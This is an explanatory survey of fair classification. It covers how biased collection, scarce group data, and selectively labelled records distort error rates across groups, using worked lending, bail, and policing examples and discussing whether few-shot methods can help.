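# Sampling bias and scarce labelled data in fair classification, and whether few-shot methods can help

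## Groups, error rates and three ways a training set can fail

Fair classification is the study of why automated decisions about people are wrong more often for some groups than for others, and of how to narrow the difference. The decisions come from a classifier, a program that takes recorded facts about a person (income and past loans, say, or a chest radiograph) and returns one of a fixed set of answers, usually yes or no. A training procedure fits the classifier's decision rule to past cases with known answers, so the rule depends on which people those cases include. When a classifier works worse for women than for men, or for Black patients than for white ones, the training data may therefore be the cause. If one dataset has too few people from some group, other datasets may help fill the gap.

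### Learning by average error

Each past case is a labelled example. It has features, which are the facts available at the time of the decision, and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the classifier should predict, such as whether a borrower repaid or a radiograph showed a fracture. Many datasets also record a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age, and everyone who shares a value of it belongs to the same group. Developers divide the examples into a training set and a test set. They fit the classifier to the training set and hold back the test set until the end, because a classifier will look better than it is on the examples it was fitted to. A good test result applies only to people like those in the test set. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that nothing guarantees the classifier will be used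 on similar people.

Fitting means searching a family of possible rules for the one with the lowest average error. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Examples*, write the quantity as

R(h) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where h is a candidate rule, xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and label of example i, n is the number of examples, and ℓ is the loss, a number that measures how bad a mistake is (in the simplest version, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). Sort the examples into two groups, A and B, and the sum splits:

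R = w × R(A) + (1 − w) × R(B)

Here R(A) and R(B) are the average losses within each group, and w is A's share of the examples, so each group's influence on the average equals its share of the data. With 950 examples from A and 50 from B, one extra point of error on A cancels nineteen points of improvement on B. Training will therefore reject any rule that lowers B's error by less than nineteen points for each point it adds to A's.

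This matters only when no single rule suits both groups. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) illustrate it in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* with the SAT, the American university entrance test. Suppose the majority hires tutors, sits the test several times and reports only the best score, while the minority does none of this. The same score then predicts different college results in the two groups, and a rule that ignores group membership will mostly fit the majority's pattern. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) add in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that the effect can reinforce itself. For example, non-native speakers may stop using a speech recogniser that works badly for them, which shrinks their share of the next round of data.

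A group's share of the training data and its number of examples are separate issues. Collecting twenty times as many records from the same source would give group B 1,000 examples instead of 50, but its influence would still be 5%. *Proxy Fairness* (2018) lists the "tyranny of the majority" and a shortage of samples as two different obstacles. Low influence is not always the main problem, either. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that in consumer credit, fitting a separate model for each group or weighting groups differently in training did little to narrow the gap in how well scores predict. Differences in the credit records themselves, such as short histories and few past loans, explained about half of that gap.

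### Measuring the difference between groups

The usual fairness measures all come from counting four kinds of case. The invented figures below describe a lender's classifier, where "would repay" is the positive label and approval is the positive prediction.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would repay, approved | 384 | 64 |
| Would repay, refused | 96 | 16 |
| Would default, approved | 32 | 24 |
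| Would default, refused | 288 | 96 |
| Base rate | 480/800 = 60% | 80/200 = 40% |
| Selection rate | 416/800 = 52% | 88/200 = 44% |
| True positive rate | 384/480 = 80% | 64/80 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 32/320 = 10% | 24/120 = 20% |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. The selection rate is the share of the group that the classifier marks positive. The true positive rate, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of the group's truly positive cases that the classifier marks positive. The false positive rate is the share of its truly negative cases that the classifier marks positive.

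Three fairness conditions follow, each an equation between groups.

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: Pr(approved | A) = Pr(approved | B). The lender fails it, at 52% against 44%.
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: Pr(approved | A, would repay) = Pr(approved | B, would repay). The lender meets it, at 80% in both groups.
- Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The lender fails it, because it approves 10% of the future defaulters in A and 20% of those in B.

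Some researchers report a ratio instead of a difference. The lender's demographic parity ratio is 44/52, or about 0.85, where 1 means perfect parity.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. First, a perfect classifier violates it whenever base rates differ. Here, such a classifier would approve exactly the people who would repay, 60% of A and 40% of B. Second, a very bad classifier can satisfy it. A lender that knew nothing about group B could match A's 52% approval rate by approving 104 of B's 200 applicants at random, but only about 42 of the 104 would repay. Hardt and his co-authors note that such behaviour can arise naturally when a group has little or no training data, so demographic parity is a poor way to detect the problems caused by scarce data.

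The conditions also conflict. Chouldechova and Roth describe a theorem that, outside trivial cases, no classifier can equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive value (the share of approved people who do repay) all at once. Suppose, for example, that the lender in the table cut B's false positive rate to A's 10%. It would then approve 64 good payers and 12 defaulters in B, so 84% of B's approved applicants would repay, against 92% of A's, because B has more defaulters. An auditor's choice of measure can change the verdict. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, tested models that predict reoffending and found statistically significant bias against Black people under several definitions, and no bias or bias against white people under others.

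A gap in error rates does not by itself show that a group lacked data. Most classifiers compute a score and answer yes above some threshold, so two groups can have different error rates just because one group's scores run higher overall. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared race groups within each of two hospitals for 117 chest radiograph models. It found no significant race difference in any model's ranking, meaning how well the scores separate images with a finding from images without it. Yet at the shared threshold, the false positive rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 false positives per 100 healthy images, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6. A group that is rare in the training data may well have worse ranking, and better data is a more obvious remedy for that than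 for a gap caused by higher scores.

### Three different failures

*Fair Meta-Learning* (Slack, Friedler and Givental, 2019) lists three faults a dataset can have: it can be biased in its collection, have very few examples, or otherwise fail to represent the people on whom developers will use the classifier. People often call all three "biased data", but they need different repairs. One useful way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the developers gathered ten times as many records from the same source.

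If the collection process is biased, collecting more data would not remove the bias. Data from a smartphone app miss many older and poorer people, however long the app runs. Uneven monitoring can also bias the data. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019) describes managers who watch one group of employees more closely and so record more lateness in it, even if everyone is late equally often. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are recorded for only a quarter of a population, and half of those outcomes are positive. With no assumption about the other three quarters, the true base rate could be anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5%, and a million more records from the same process would not narrow that range.

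If a training set has too few examples, ten times as much data would fix much of the problem. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, an engineer finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men, collects many more images of women, and sees the performance improve. D'Alessandro and colleagues explain that when a group has little data, a learning procedure tends to fall back on the average trend to avoid fitting noise. If the group is absent altogether, there is no data for estimating its outcomes.

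The remaining failure is a mismatch between the training data and the target population, the people to whom the classifier will be applied. The data may be ample and honestly collected but describe a different population. Suresh and Guttag give the examples of data that represent Boston well but Indianapolis badly, and data that represent Boston as it was thirty years ago. Collecting more data from the same source doesn't correct the mismatch. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) discusses a review of clinical AI which found that 71% of the studies used patients from at least one of California, Massachusetts and New York, while 34 states contributed no patients.

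(Label bias, where the recorded outcomes are themselves systematically wrong for one group, is yet another fault, and it can be present in a sample with exactly the right people in it.)

### Why a representative sample can still be too small

Suresh and Guttag show that if a group makes up 5% of the population, even a sample that mirrors the population perfectly will probably produce a model that is less reliable for that group.

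In a sample of 1,000 records, the 5% group supplies 50. With a base rate of 20% in both groups, 10 of those are positive examples, compared with 190 from the other 950 people. If the developers set aside a fifth of the records for testing, the small group has about 8 positive examples for training and 2 for the test. A true positive rate computed from two people can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Ten is also only the expected number of positive examples, and the count in random samples of this size would often fall between 7 and 13. To expect 100 positive examples from the group, the developers would need 10,000 records.

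Average error barely reflects any of this. A classifier that answered "no" for all 50 people in the group would make 10 mistakes, adding only one percentage point to the error over all 1,000 people, but its true positive rate for the group would be zero. Suresh and Guttag describe a similar problem with facial analysis software. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common benchmarks, so poor performance on their faces barely lowered a product's overall score.

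Part of the confusion comes from the word "representative". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard distinguish a sample that is a miniature of the population, with every group in proportion, from one that aims at coverage, with enough of every kind of person. They compared the two on census records of 195,665 working Californians, of whom 0.9% were Native American. A miniature of 31,306 people would include only about 280 of them. They fitted models of income to each kind of sample and measured how far predictions depended on being white or Native American, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure was 0.24 for the miniature and 0.16 for a sample that favoured unusual people, though the latter had a higher overall squared error (0.83 against 0.79). Another way of sampling for coverage only lowered the figure to 0.21. So coverage can make predictions more even, but not reliably, and it can increase overall error.

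### Where the problem arises

Credit is a clear case of biased collection, because a lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. According to *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026), lenders often estimate scores on accepted applicants and then apply them to all applicants. In the 2012 data from the American lending platform LendingClub that Mansouri uses, 390,644 applications led to 53,367 loans with known repayment, about one in seven. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of the accepted applicants defaulted. Defaults are therefore scarce even in the selected sample. A group that made up 5% of the accepted applicants and defaulted at the average rate would contribute about eight.

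In medical imaging, the usual complaint is that datasets include too few patients from some groups. In collections of skin-lesion photographs, often more than 70% of the images show fair skin, according to *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026). Test data has the same problem. The chest radiograph test sets that Lotfinia and colleagues used for comparisons by race had 10,972 white patients and 552 Hispanic or Latino patients, all 552 from the same hospital.

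Courts and parole boards use recidivism scores to estimate whether a person will reoffend, and they face the same difficulty as the lender. Chouldechova and Roth observe that we learn whether somebody reoffends only if a judge releases them. Here a positive prediction counts against the person, so a false positive harms them. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones.

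### Few-shot learning

Few-shot learning uses prior knowledge to learn a new task from a handful of labelled examples. Wang and colleagues explain that prior knowledge is necessary because, with few examples, the average loss on the training set can be far from the loss on the whole population, so the rule that minimises it often fits accidents of the sample. Prior knowledge can add examples, exclude implausible rules, or start the search near a good rule. In drug discovery, a model can predict whether a new molecule is toxic from a few laboratory results on that molecule and many on similar ones. A group with 10 positive examples presents a similar problem. A hospital with few patients from some group might use data from other hospitals, and a lender might use data from its branches in other regions. In *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML*, Slack, Friedler and Givental (2019) gave the name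 K-shot fairness to the goal of training a fair model on a new task with only K data points. K counts all the examples there, whereas in ordinary few-shot classification it usually counts the examples of each class. Their method, Fair-MAML, learns from related tasks a starting point that a few examples can adjust.

Borrowing from other datasets seems to address a shortage of examples. It may also help when the training population differs from the one where the model will be used, if a few labelled cases from the new population are available. It helps much less with biased collection, because lenders who all turn away the same kind of applicant have the same gap in their records, and pooling the records will not fill it. The benefit also depends on the source of the borrowed data. In *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) trained image classifiers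 on eight datasets. Compared with no prior training, prior training on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points, and prior training on different datasets raised it by 23.75. Individual results varied widely. On a collection of handwritten characters, with 20 classes and five examples of each, accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 72.6% depending on which outside dataset was used for prior training.

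## Biased collection: how missing cases and past decisions distort a classifier

How much missing data harms a classifier depends on which people are missing. If positive examples from one group go missing at random, training can produce a rule that rejects the whole group, and requiring equal true positive rates can fully correct this error. If a past decision-maker, such as a loan officer, determined whose outcomes were recorded, a classifier that meets the same requirement can still treat a group badly while passing every fairness test on the available records.

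### Losing positive examples at random

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, use a three-step model of a decision such as hiring, with an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B.

1. Each group has a best rule, the most accurate one that the features allow. The rules for A and B may use the features differently, but each accepts the same share p of its group.
2. The features do not settle the outcome. Every person has the same chance η, below one half, of having the opposite label to the one that the best rule predicts.
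3. All of A's examples reach the training set, and so do all of B's negative examples. Each positive example from B stays with probability β and otherwise disappears. This could happen if strong candidates from B have other options and never apply.

If η is 0.3, then of 100 people from B whom the best rule accepts, 70 are positive and 30 are negative. Accepting them all makes 30 mistakes, and rejecting them all makes 70. If β is one third, about 23 of the positives stay in the training set, alongside all 30 negatives. On these records, accepting everyone still makes 30 mistakes but rejecting everyone makes only 23, so the best-fitting rule rejects them. In the rest of B, negatives outnumbered positives even before positives were removed, so the rule rejects everyone in B.

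The flip happens when (1 − η)β falls below η. With η at 0.3, that means losing more than about 57% of B's positives. Extra data doesn't help. If two-thirds of the positives were lost, 7,000 positives and 3,000 negatives would become about 2,333 and 3,000, and the classifier would still learn the wrong rule. If η were zero, the best rule would accept no negatives, and enough data would reveal that rule even if few positives survived. So the harm comes from missing positives combined with outcomes that the features predict imperfectly, as in lending, hiring and bail.

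### When equal opportunity recovers the best rule

Blum and Stangl's remedy is to choose the rule with the lowest average error on the biased records from among those with equal true positive rates in A and B on the same records. This works only if the best rule satisfies that constraint on the biased data and no other rule that satisfies it has a lower error there.

The best rule still accepts the same share of positives in both groups after the data loss. Positives disappear from B without regard to their features, so those that remain are a random sample of B's positives. Suppose the best rule accepts half of each group, and 100 of 200 people from B are positive, of whom it accepts 70. If only 33 of those positives remain in the data, the rule accepts about 23 of them, which is still 70%, the same as in A.

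To see whether another rule could do better, add 800 people from A and count mistakes on the biased records.

| Rule | Mistakes on A | Mistakes on B | Total | True positive rate, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each group | 240 | 40 | 280 | 70% / 70% |
| Best rule for A, reject all of B | 240 | 33 | 273 | 70% / 0% |
| Reject everyone | 400 | 33 | 433 | 0% / 0% |
| Accept everyone | 400 | 100 | 500 | 100% / 100% |

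Ordinary training rejects everyone in B, because that results in 273 mistakes, compared with 280 for the best rule. Under the constraint, a classifier that rejects everyone in B must also reject everyone in A, which would result in 433 mistakes. Constrained training therefore selects the best rule.

The full theorem covers a wider model. B's positives survive with probability β₊, B's negatives survive with probability β₋, and each surviving positive then has a probability ν of carrying a wrong negative label. Let r be B's share of the population. The most accurate rule on the biased data that satisfies equal opportunity is the best rule for the true population if both of these hold:

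(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The top inequality means that the best rule makes fewer mistakes on the biased data than rejecting everyone would, and the bottom one means the same for accepting everyone. These two comparisons are enough because, among the rules the proof still has to consider, the error changes linearly between the best rule and either extreme. In the example, the two expressions are about 0.31 and 0.44. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both inequalities hold however severe the bias is. A large group A helps because its data is unbiased, so rejecting or accepting everyone produces many errors on it.

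The other assumptions are more demanding. Both groups must have the same p and the same η, which makes their true base rates equal. The chance of losing or mislabelling an example can depend only on its group and label, and the data must be unlimited. Blum and Stangl accept that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to alleged crimes that groups commit at similar rates, though police arrest them at very different rates.

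Other constraints do worse in this model. Demographic parity fails even when the features predict the outcome perfectly. If half of each group is positive and half of B's positives are missing from the data, the best rule accepts one third of B's remaining examples and one half of A's, which violates demographic parity. Equalized odds works when positives are missing but not when labels are flipped. Weighting each remaining positive in B by 1/β also corrects for the missing positives. Developers can infer β by comparing the base rates of A and B in the records, but only because the model assumes that the true base rates are equal.

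Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a simpler explanation of the result. Suppose a score s is a person's true probability of being positive. When the labels are correct, losing examples from B changes the score that a classifier learns to

s′ = s / [(1 − c)s + c], where c = β₋/β₊

In the example c is 3, so a true probability of 0.7 becomes 0.44, and 0.3 becomes 0.125. Every score in B is too low, but the order of the scores is unchanged. Lowering B's threshold to anywhere between 0.125 and 0.44 restores the best rule, and the equal opportunity constraint leads training to such a threshold. Sharma and Deshpande also show that η can vary from person to person, up to a limit, as long as the base rates stay equal. When η is constant, they prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.

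The assumption of unlimited data matters a lot. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated the model with a minority of 20%, η at 0.4, and a classifier with only seven parameters. The constrained classifier matched the best rule almost perfectly at every level of bias with 30,000 training examples, but not with 300 or 3,000. About 6,000 of the 30,000 examples belong to the minority before any positives are removed, which is far more than a small group usually supplies. The result also failed completely when Akpinar and colleagues relaxed some assumptions about the groups and the type of bias.

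### Fair classifiers trained on deliberately biased data

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested existing fair classifiers under this kind of bias, using a synthetic dataset and four real ones, on income, bank marketing, credit risk and reoffending, of 1,000 to 45,000 people each. They kept between 10% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive training examples and, independently, between 10% and 100% of its negative ones, which gave 100 combinations. Separately, they flipped up to 90% of the group's positive labels to negative. They did not alter the test data, and they ran each experiment five times.

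They compared ordinary logistic regression with eight fair classification methods and a variant of one of them. Some change the training data, some add a fairness term or constraint to training, and some adjust the predictions afterwards. Many of the methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias grew. One of them, prejudice remover, did so badly on the COMPAS reoffending data that its results fell outside the plotted range. Ordinary logistic regression was fairly stable and was often fairer than methods designed for fairness.

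Three methods stayed stable in both error and fairness:

- Reweighing gives each combination of group and label a weight that makes label and group independent in the training set.
- Adaptive reweighing, from Jiang and Nachum, adjusts the weights repeatedly during training.
- Exponentiated gradient, from Agarwal and colleagues, trains under a fairness constraint and produces a random mixture of classifiers.

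Exponentiated gradient is the closest of the three to Blum and Stangl's remedy, and its success suggests that their result has some practical value outside the idealised model. But its deterministic version, which uses the same constraint but picks a single classifier, was very unstable. The way the software enforces the constraint therefore matters, as well as the constraint itself.

Sharma and colleagues give a theoretical reason why reweighing is stable. They prove that the reweighed loss on the biased data stays within fixed multiples of the loss on the original data, however many examples are missing. The multiples depend on how uneven in size the combinations of group and label were originally. If the smallest combination is half the size of the largest, the reweighed loss can be anywhere from one sixteenth of the original loss to eight times it. Their guarantee for the final classifier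 allows a loss at least sixteen times the best possible. That gives no useful bound if the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

All the injected bias was random within a group and label, as in Blum and Stangl's model. But loan officers, judges and police officers leave people out based on their features.

### Whose outcomes get recorded

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, study data in which an earlier decision determined which cases have outcomes. They call such data censored. Other researchers use the term selective labels, which Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the problem in 2017. Fields differ in how much their records contain about the people without outcomes.

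| Field | Who decided | True outcome known for | Records on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Loan officer or earlier model | Approved applicants | The application, with no repayment outcome |
| Bail | Judge | Defendants released before trial | The case file, and a court appearance that detention ensured |
| Policing | Officer on the street | People whom police stopped and searched | Nothing |

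The bail records are the most misleading, because they look complete. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, examined 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. About 3.8% of defendants failed to appear in court, but only 0.01% of those denied bail did, since they were in jail and officials could bring them to the hearing. A classifier trained on these labels would learn that the defendants judges trusted least are the most likely to appear. Defendants who had not paid their bail in full appeared 99.3% of the time, usually because they were also in jail.

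### Fair on the records, unfair in the population

Kallus and Zhou measure unfairness as the inequity of opportunity, which is the difference between two groups' true positive rates among some set of people E:

ε(E) = Pr(approved | A, would repay, E) − Pr(approved | B, would repay, E)

A positive value means that B is worse off. Developers can calculate ε directly when E is the set of people with recorded outcomes, but usually not when E is the target population. The standard adjustment, from Hardt and colleagues, gives each group its own score threshold so that ε is zero on the records. Kallus and Zhou use the term "residual unfairness" for any inequity that remains in the target population.

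Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants who would repay a loan, with credit scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. In the past, the lender approved applicants from A who scored above 20 and applicants from B who scored above 60. Its records therefore contain 80 good payers from A and 40 from B. The developers now want a rule that approves 75% of the good payers in each group.

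| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers in the records | 80 (scores 20–100) | 40 (scores 60–100) |
| Threshold that approves 75% of them | 40 | 70 |
| True positive rate on the records | 60/80 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 60/100 = 60% | 30/100 = 30% |

ε is zero on the records but 30 percentage points among all applicants. Harsh screening removed B's good payers with low and medium scores, so the ones who got through have unusually high scores. A threshold that three quarters of them clear is too high for B as a whole.

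Kallus and Zhou prove that the residual inequity always equals the difference between the two groups' changes in true positive rate, where a group's change is its rate in the target population minus its rate on the records. In the example, the changes are −15 points for A and −45 for B, which gives the 30-point gap. Any lender that prefers likely payers will have records with higher scores than its applicants, whatever their group. If this increase is larger for B across a range of thresholds, every equal opportunity rule with its thresholds in that range will disadvantage B. Kallus and Zhou describe the cause as "disparate benefit of the doubt", meaning that the lender went further down the ranking of creditworthy applicants from A than from B.

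In policing the same thing happens with the direction of screening reversed. The favourable label is innocence, and the classifier scores how likely a person is to be innocent. If officers stop members of B on weaker grounds, the police records will include many innocent people from B who score as very likely to be innocent. A threshold based on those people is then too high for the rest of the innocent members of B, and the rule targets too many of them.

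Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants, half from each of two groups, and gave each applicant a number of bank accounts and a number of late payments. The disadvantaged group had fewer accounts and more late payments on average. The simulated lender had approved each applicant with a probability equal to their true chance of repaying, with no added prejudice. This meant approving about two thirds of the advantaged group and one third of the disadvantaged one. The classifier used the exact probability of repayment as its score. Even so, for every threshold on the advantaged group, the standard adjustment on the approved applicants' records set a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group than an adjustment on the full population would have. Every rule that gave the groups equal true positive rates between 58% and 95% on the records put the disadvantaged group at a disadvantage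 in the full population.

It can be hard to guess which group biased collection will disadvantage, because a small change in the screening criterion can reverse the result. In data on credit card holders, Kallus and Zhou compared people above and below the median age of about 32. When they dropped the bottom tenth by income, the resulting "fair" rules disadvantaged the young. When they dropped the bottom tenth by income per dependent instead, the rules disadvantaged the older group. The result reversed because older people tend to earn more but also have larger households.

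### New York's stop-and-frisk records

Stop, Question and Frisk was a New York police programme under which officers could stop people on reasonable suspicion, question them and sometimes search them. Police stopped about 600,000 people in 2011, and around 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. The programme led to a federal court case over racial discrimination.

Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on stops for suspected possession of a weapon to predict whether a search would find nothing. They imagined the police using this score to choose whom to stop, and applied the standard adjustment to make the rule fair across five racial groups. They estimated how the rule would treat the city's residents using survey data on the racial make-up of each police precinct. The table gives the percentage of innocent people whom the rule would target.

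| | Equal opportunity: stop records | Equal opportunity: city | Equalized odds: stop records | Equalized odds: city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |

Both rules look perfectly even on the stop records. In the city, however, the equal opportunity rule would wrongly target white Hispanic people almost twice as often as white people. The equalized odds rule narrows this gap but leaves every other group worse off than white residents. It also misses 22% of white people who carry weapons and 12% of white Hispanic people who do, although both figures are 20% on the stop records.

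The city figures are estimates, because nobody searched the residents whom police did not stop. Kallus and Zhou assume that within each race and precinct, residents resemble the people in the stop records on all other features. Those features include about 30 reasons for suspicion, which officers recorded only during stops. It is hard to say what "furtive movement" would mean for someone whom no officer was watching. The size of each gap is therefore uncertain, but the direction is more believable, because anyone can check that stops were concentrated in different precincts from the ones where most New Yorkers live.

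### Reweighting the records, and the benchmark it needs

Kallus and Zhou repair the threshold by counting some records more than others, a form of importance weighting. Each record gets the weight

w(x, a) = Pr(in the target population | x, a) / Pr(in the records | x, a)

where x stands for the features and a for the group. A group's true positive rate in the target population is then the total weight of its good payers whom the rule approves, divided by the total weight of all its good payers in the records.

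In the invented example, suppose the lender had also approved a random quarter of B's applicants who scored below 60. Its records would include 15 of the 60 good payers in that range, each with a weight of 4. Adding the 40 good payers above 60 gives a weighted total of 100, the true number of good payers in B. A threshold of 40 would approve the 40 good payers in the upper range and 5 in the lower range, whose combined weight is 20. The developers would correctly estimate a true positive rate of 60%, the same as in A. If the lender had approved nobody below 60, weighting could not help, because there would be no records from that range to weight.

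The repair therefore works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval and the past decision depended only on features in the data. A loan officer who turned people down because of an impression in an interview would break the second condition. It would also fail if some applicants took loans elsewhere and the better credit risks tended to get those offers.

Correcting for missing cases also requires benchmark data, which is information about the target population. A lender that keeps rejected applications already has this data and can use it to estimate each applicant's probability of approval. Police have no records of people they did not stop, so Kallus and Zhou had to compare the stop records with census data. They say such extra information is rarely available. Such benchmarks usually cover only a few features, such as race and place of residence, so analysts have to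 make assumptions about the rest.

Zhu, Sabri and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling*, propose a method for developers who have no unbiased sample. The developers first draw a diagram of what influenced the selection of records, such as neighbourhood. The method then calculates the range of unfairness consistent with the diagram, the records and any outside statistics, and trains a model whose worst case is acceptable. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with nine invented crime records, of which police selected six. The model is right about all six and wrong about the other three. They also prove that selection does not always make a model unfair, and give conditions for when it does. The guarantee depends on the diagram being correct, and developers have to draw it from background knowledge.

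### Why the same constraint repairs one bias and hides the other

Equal opportunity compares groups' true positive rates, which depend only on the positives in each group, so it works on biased records if the positives there are typical of their group. This holds in Blum and Stangl's model because examples disappear without regard to their features. Every classifier then has the same true positive rate before and after the loss, so equal rates across groups in the records mean equal rates in the population. But when a lender screens on features, the good payers in its records are the ones who looked best on those features, so the true positive rate on the records is misleading.

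Kallus and Zhou prove that if past selection depended only on group membership, the gap between groups in the records equals the gap in the population. A lender that approved a random half of group A and a random tenth of group B would be grossly unfair, but its records could still be used to adjust a classifier correctly. They add that real selection usually works through proxies for the group, such as precinct, in which case the result doesn't apply.

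The two kinds of bias also damage different parts of the classifier. Random loss of positives lowers B's scores, turning 0.7 into 0.44, but keeps their order, so a new threshold fixes the problem. Screening on recorded features can leave the scores correct. Approved and rejected applicants with the same features repay equally often, so with enough records a model of the approved applicants is also right for the rejected ones. The error arises when the developers use the records to choose the thresholds. In the invented lending example, the two groups were identical, so a single cut-off would have been fair, and adjusting the thresholds created the 30-point gap.

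Losing positives at random lowers B's base rate in the records, whereas harsh screening by a lender raises it above the rate among all B's applicants. A developer who sees only the finished records may not be able to tell which happened, because the true rate isn't available for comparison. The developer therefore has to choose a repair based on knowledge of how the records were produced.

### Work on selective labels since 2025

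Recent work also examines the problem of testing models on censored data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing a lending model only on approved applicants systematically misstates its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that testing on censored data can overstate accuracy where it matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

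*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a lender audits its current rule using only the people that rule approved. Every good payer in the audit was approved, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group. The equal opportunity gap is therefore always zero, no matter whom the lender rejects.

In a simulation of repeated lending, applicants have a credit score from 1 to 10, which goes up a point when they repay a loan and down a point when they default. One simulated lender aimed only for profit, and three others used algorithms meant to limit unfairness. The true gap in true positive rates was 0.38 for the profit-seeking lender and between 0.30 and 0.41 for the other three. The fairness algorithms had nothing to correct because they measured the gap on approved applicants, where it was always zero.

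Another option is to predict the missing outcomes and include the predictions in the audit. The error in a group's estimated base rate is then its rejection rate times the average prediction error among those rejected. Suppose a lender rejects 60% of B and overestimates the rejected applicants' repayment rate by 10 points. Its estimate of B's base rate will be 6 points too high. If it rejects 20% of A and overestimates their repayment rate by 5 points, its estimate for A will be 1 point too high, and the estimated difference between the groups will be off by 5 points.

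There are several ways to fill in missing outcomes, and the choice can matter more than the choice of model. Steging and Zbiegień tried five on the Pennsylvania bail cases:

- keep the recorded labels, which assumes that detained defendants would have come to court anyway;
- treat every detention as a failure to appear, which assumes that the judges were always right;
- drop the cases without a reliable outcome;
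- drop them and reweight the remaining cases;
- copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants.

Steging and Zbiegień trained three types of model with each method of handling the missing outcomes. The method of filling in outcomes changed the predicted risks more than the type of model did. Reweighting made almost no difference compared with simply dropping the cases. No test on these records can settle which method is right, because each depends on an assumption about what detained people would have done if released. On the cases with known outcomes, all the models scored between about 10 and 11.5 on a correlation scale from −100 to 100, so the methods looked about equally weak. Steging and Zbiegień left the effect on fairness between groups for later work.

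The problem continues after deployment, since a new model also determines whose outcomes are observed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem for models that also change the behaviour of the people they score. In each round the decision-maker publishes a model, sees everyone's features, and learns outcomes only for people who score above the threshold. Retraining on those people alone therefore uses a sample filtered by the previous model's threshold.

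Valdrighi and colleagues try to break the loop by making the lender explore. Their algorithm predicts missing outcomes, and penalises the lender when the people it rejects differ too much from those it has accepted before. The lender therefore approves some applicants it would otherwise reject as too risky, and learns whether they repay. In the lending simulation this cut the true gap to 0.03, against 0.05 for a comparison algorithm that could see everyone's true outcome. The exploring lender earned less, however. Each lender started with 1,000 units, and the average result was 1,246 for the exploring lender and 1,625 for the profit-seeking one. In a second simulation, based on a Brazilian school exam, the gap only fell from 0.15 to 0.12. Exploration can also harm applicants, because in the lending simulation anyone who takes a risky loan and defaults loses a point of credit score.

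## Too few examples from one group

Even a sample that mirrors the population can include too few people from a small group. Collecting more records from that group is the obvious remedy, but it may do little if the group's high error rate comes from features that predict its outcomes poorly or from a type of model that does not suit it.

### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts. This expected error is the average over all the training sets of a given size that developers might have drawn.

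- Noise is the error of the best possible rule for the recorded features. If two patients have identical records and only one of them dies, no rule can be right about both.
- Bias is the difference between that best rule and the rule that training typically produces. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has bias, however many points there are. (This statistical meaning has nothing to do with biased collection.)
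- Variance is the extra error from the luck of the draw. It is large when different training sets lead to very different rules.

The gap between groups A and B is then

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

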